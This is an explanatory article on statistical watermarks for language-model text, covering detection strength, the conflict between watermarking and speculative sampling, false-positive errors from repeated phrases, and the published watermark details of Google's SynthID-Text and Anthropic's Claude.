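He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, measure how strongly a watermark ties a token to the key. Let P be the model's distribution for the next token and P_key the distribution once the key is fixed. The strength is the average over keys of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

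D = average over keys of Σ P_key(w) × ln( P_key(w) / P(w) ).

Under the best possible test, the p-value of a marked text of n tokens falls roughly as e^(−nD). Therefore

b ≈ nD / ln 2.

If the watermark preserves every token's probability on average over keys, D equals the entropy of P minus the average entropy of P_key. D therefore cannot exceed the entropy of P, and it equals that entropy exactly when the key leaves only one possible token. At this maximum, each bit of entropy adds one bit to b, so ten tokens with two bits of entropy each are enough for b = 20.

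(The theorem on p-values assumes bounded likelihood ratios, which strictly excludes watermarks of maximum strength. For these, the probability that unmarked text agrees with the key throughout is 2^-H(x), which leads to the same result.)

The best possible test needs the model's probabilities, which a real detector doesn't have. The last column of this table shows how many tokens the ordinary Gumbel detector needs, using a standard bound on sums of exponential variables:

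| Choice at each token | Entropy per token | Tokens for b = 20, best test | Tokens for b = 20, Gumbel detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely options | 2 bits | 10 | 40 |
| Two equally likely options | 1 bit | 20 | 147 |
| Four options at every fourth token, one elsewhere | 0.5 bits | 40 | 445 |

At these lengths the average marked text just reaches the threshold, so the Gumbel detector catches about half of marked texts. It needs more tokens than the best test because it uses only how high each token's number is and can't check whether the key would have selected that token. Predictable tokens widen the gap because they add random variation to the score but no evidence.

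The Gumbel method always reaches the maximum strength. SynthID-Text approaches it as rounds are added, because repeated rounds eventually put all the probability on one token. Yet Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text with 30 rounds was easier to detect than the Gumbel method at the same length, especially at low entropy. The two results are compatible because D describes a test that uses the model's probabilities, while the experiments used detectors without access to them.

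### Letting a small model write ahead

A large model normally needs a full run to generate each token, which leaves much of the hardware idle. In speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one run. If a token has probability Q under the draft model and P under the large model, the software accepts it with probability min(1, P/Q). At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens for which P is greater than Q, with probability proportional to P − Q.

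Suppose the draft model gives "grey" a probability of 80% and "overcast" 20%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The software always accepts "overcast", and accepts "grey" with probability 0.6/0.8 = 75%. "Grey" therefore appears 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time, matching the large model. The software replaces every rejected "grey" with "overcast", which brings "overcast" to 40%.

The acceptance rate is the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of the two probabilities, here 0.6 + 0.2 = 80%. No other procedure can accept more proposals and still reproduce the large model's distribution. If the large model accepts all K proposals, the same run supplies one more token, so each step produces between 1 and K + 1 tokens.

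### Why full strength and full acceptance conflict

Hu and Huang (2024) proved in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models* that a watermark cannot always keep both its full strength and the highest acceptance rate. They define a watermark as keeping its strength only if the final token has exactly the distribution that the watermark would give the large model under the same key.

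When a watermark's key determines the token, the draft model's proposal is useful only if the key selects the same token for the draft and target models. If the two models have identical probabilities, the software should accept every proposal, so both models must use the same rule for turning a key into a token.

Suppose one distribution chooses between "grey" and "cold", a second between "grey" and "wet", and a third between "cold" and "wet", each with equal probability. Any two of them share one word, so ordinary speculative sampling between them accepts 50% of proposals. But under any given key, at most one of the three pairs can agree. If the key selects "grey" for both distributions that contain it, the third has to produce a different word. The three agreement rates therefore add up to at most 100%, so at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time.

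An operator can instead watermark the draft model and accept proposals by the usual random rule. This keeps the highest acceptance rate, but the key no longer determines the text. In the earlier example, someone who knows that the key made the draft model propose "grey" can't tell whether the software accepted it. The watermark's strength falls from 0.97 bits per token to 0.32.

Dathathri and colleagues offer operators a "high-detectability" version, which preserves the watermark but may slow generation, and a "fast" version, which preserves the acceptance rate but may weaken the watermark.

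### A curve instead of a yes or no

Hu and Huang treat watermark strength as either kept or lost. He and colleagues measure it with D, so they can ask how much strength is possible at each acceptance rate. For each rate r, their trade-off curve gives the largest D that any method in a chosen family reaches with an acceptance rate of at least r. In the simplest family, each model's keyed distribution is mixed with its ordinary one, and varying the two models' mixing shares produces the curve.

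They plot the curves for a vocabulary of ten tokens. The draft model gives one token 40%, while the large model gives it only 10% and spreads the difference over the others. The highest possible acceptance rate is 70%, and the large model's entropy is 3.10 bits. For the Gumbel method, their probabilities lead to these values:

| Method | Acceptance rate | Strength per token |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 70% | 0 |
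| Same key for both models, full strength | 63% | 3.10 bits |
| Watermarked draft, random acceptance and replacement (Hu and Huang) | 70% | 2.09 bits |
| Watermarked draft and replacement, random acceptance (Dathathri and colleagues) | 70% | 2.77 bits |

Watermarking the replacement tokens recovers much of the loss, because the only remaining uncertainty is whether the software accepted the proposed token. Watermarking at full strength lowers the acceptance rate by seven percentage points here. The reduction depends on how the two models differ, and it is zero if they always agree.

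### Taking the acceptance decision from the key

He and colleagues remove the remaining uncertainty by also using a keyed number u for the acceptance decision. The software accepts a proposal if u is below min(1, P/Q). Separate parts of the key control the draft, the acceptance decision and the replacement, so the key determines every token.

They prove that this method keeps each token's usual probability on average, has the highest possible acceptance rate, and reaches the maximum D. In the ten-token example, it combines 70% acceptance with 3.10 bits. This does not contradict Hu and Huang, because the final token only has to follow from the key and need not be the one the watermark would have chosen for the large model alone.

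The detector still cannot determine which key produced a given token, so it must choose between the token's score under the draft key and its score under the replacement key. It can compute u, but not the acceptance probability, which depends on both models. For the Gumbel method, He and colleagues therefore use training texts to set a fixed cutoff. The detector uses the draft score if u is below the cutoff and the replacement score otherwise. The earlier approach picked one of the two scores at random, in proportion to the average acceptance rate.

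This use of u does not weaken the false-positive bound. In unmarked text, u is independent of both scores, so the selected score has the same distribution as before. A detector that always took the higher score would flag unmarked text more often. For SynthID-Text, He and colleagues train a small neural network to set the cutoff for each token from its digits. The scores of unmarked text then have no simple formula, so the researchers have to estimate the threshold from human-written texts.

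### Measured speeds and detection rates

He and colleagues tested the method on answers to questions from an online forum, with Llama-68M as the draft for Llama-7B and Gemma-2B as the draft for Gemma-7B. They measured these times in milliseconds per token:

| Large model | Watermark | No draft model | 2 proposals | 3 proposals | 4 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | – | 15.0 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
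| Llama-7B | Gumbel | 22.1 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-7B | SynthID-Text | 44.9 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Gemma-7B | None | – | 22.7 | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Gumbel | 29.2 | 26.0 | 26.8 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-7B | SynthID-Text | 41.3 | 38.1 | 35.6 | 41.1 |

The number of tokens per step was practically the same with and without a watermark, as expected from the theorem. It ranged from 1.8 to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.4 to 3.3 for Gemma. The time per token fell much less than these figures would suggest. With four proposals, Gemma produced 3.3 tokens per step under the Gumbel method, but the time per token fell by only 1%. He et al. mention computing the watermark and switching between models as possible reasons, but did not investigate them.

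With two proposals, speculative sampling with the Gumbel watermark on Llama took 23% less time than generation without a draft model, but 14% more than speculative sampling without a watermark. An equal acceptance rate therefore does not guarantee equal speed.

The paper plots its detection rates but doesn't give the numerical values. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new method detected more marked texts than the earlier one at the same length, for both watermarks. At 200 tokens, it came close to an ideal detector that always uses the right key. A false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to b ≈ 6.6, and the experiment's 1,000 unmarked texts were too few to test b = 20.

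### When the stated false-positive rate is wrong

Some detectors compute p-values by treating the total score as normally distributed, which can be badly wrong at strict thresholds. For a text of 100 tokens, a Gumbel detector that uses the normal distribution to set b = 20 would flag about one unmarked text in 75,000 instead of one in a million. Using the exact distribution of the total, which is known, avoids this error.

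Repeated phrases are harder to deal with. If the seed depends on the last four tokens, a five-token phrase gets the same score every time it occurs. If every line of a song appears twice, the text contains only half as many independent scores as the detector assumes, and the standard deviation of its z-score (the distance from the mean in assumed standard deviations) is √2 times too large. A threshold set for b = 20 then gives b ≈ 11, or about one false flag in 2,600 such songs. Even if only a tenth of the tokens repeat earlier phrases, the false-flag rate is about seven times too high.

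*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez et al., 2023) found that standard tests on real text produced far more false positives than predicted. It proposed using exact formulas for the false-positive rate and scoring repeated sequences only once. Giboulot and Furon's detector also scores repeated sequences only once, which helps explain why its measured false-positive rates matched the theory.

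The guarantee holds even though the words of a text depend on each other, because for a fixed text all the randomness comes from the key, and different contexts get independent seeds. It fails when a seed repeats, so the most dangerous simplification is to use one seed for the whole text.

Abdalla and Vershynin's proof uses a new colouring of the vocabulary for every token, but they remark that a single fixed colouring, in which every occurrence of "the" has the same colour, could be enough in practice. If two randomly chosen tokens of an unmarked text match 1% of the time, the difference between the text's green and red shares has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, whatever the text's length. Their threshold for b = 20 is 17 points at 1,000 tokens, so the detector would flag roughly 5% of such texts on average over keys. At 10,000 tokens the threshold falls to 5 points,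 and the detector would flag about 30%.

A recurring seed can make a model repeat itself, so SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the preceding four tokens have already served as a seed in the same response. A detector that skips the same positions loses no evidence. SynthID-Text normally clears its record of used seeds after each response. Responses to similar prompts then vary less than they would without a watermark, which an observer could notice. Keeping the record for longer reduces this effect but requires more computation and makes the watermark harder to detect.

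### A threshold that holds for every text

An operator can also use a bound that does not require independent token scores. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* gives one for models that fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right.

The detector summarises a text as a list of numbers h. Each token adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from a few secretly chosen entries, and the detector divides the result by the square root of the text's length. It compares h with a secret list u of random signs:

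score = 2 × (u · h) − c × |h|².

Here u · h is the sum of the products of matching entries, |h|² is the sum of the squares of h, and c is a positive constant. For any fixed text, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score reaches τ to e^(−cτ/2). The threshold for a false-positive bound ε = 2^-b is therefore

τ = (2/c) × ln(1/ε) ≈ 1.39 × b/c.

Each additional bit raises the threshold by the same amount. The bound holds for texts of any length, however repetitive, because it uses only the randomness of the signs. Repeated words can make h large, but the subtracted term offsets this. Since the score cannot exceed the number of entries divided by c, detection requires at least 28 entries for b = 20.

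The paper calls this threshold conservative and recommends setting one from unmarked samples of the model's output instead. This makes marked text easier to detect, but replaces a guarantee for every text with an estimate for texts like the samples. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how often marked text would reach the explicit threshold.

A finite bound on missed detections can require much longer texts. Abdalla and Vershynin guarantee detection if the average probability of not choosing the most likely token, divided by 20, exceeds their threshold by a sufficient margin. If that average is 50%, their theorem guarantees 99% detection at b = 20 only for texts of about 110,000 tokens or more. Much shorter texts are probably enough, because the factor of 20 comes from a worst-case estimate.

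### What Google and Anthropic have published

Dathathri and colleagues at Google timed Gemma 7B on four of the company's own processors. It took 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with SynthID-Text, an increase of 0.57%. The Gumbel method added 0.26% and the red-green method 0.28%. A study by He and colleagues measured much longer times for SynthID-Text than for the Gumbel method, so the overhead evidently depends on the software and hardware. Dathathri and colleagues also confirmed that their fast version of speculative sampling leaves the acceptance rate almost unchanged.

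In a comparison of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses, the shares of positive and negative ratings each differed by at most 0.02 percentage points between the two groups. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Their paper is less informative about false positives. It mainly reports detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, measured on public models. The detector can decline to judge uncertain texts, which reduces errors on the rest but leaves some texts without a result. The paper does not give a false-positive rate for Gemini's detector in use.

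Anthropic announced its own watermark on August 14, 2026, to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) confirms that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text. It calls the effect on speed negligible and notes that watermarking generates no extra tokens, but gives no measurements. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed its settings, so outsiders can't calculate how much evidence a text of a given length should provide.

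The announcement also gives no false-positive rate. It explains that confidence grows with the length of the text, that factual passages and code carry less of the watermark, and that a few corrections to a human text may be too little to detect. According to Anthropic, the detector can assign a probability that Claude generated a text, but this also requires an estimate of how many of the tested texts are marked.

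Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support the watermark. Six older ones may not apply it reliably if a user changes the sampling settings. The page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", partly because Claude may only have translated or proofread the text. Treating such text as written by Claude is a different error from flagging text that Claude never processed, and the page gives no rate for either.

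Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, to some companies and to organisations such as regulators, educational institutions and independent researchers. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in November that most people still couldn't test a text themselves. If the detector flagged a student's essay, the student would need an organisation with access to repeat the test, and without a published false-positive rate, neither could say how strong the evidence was.
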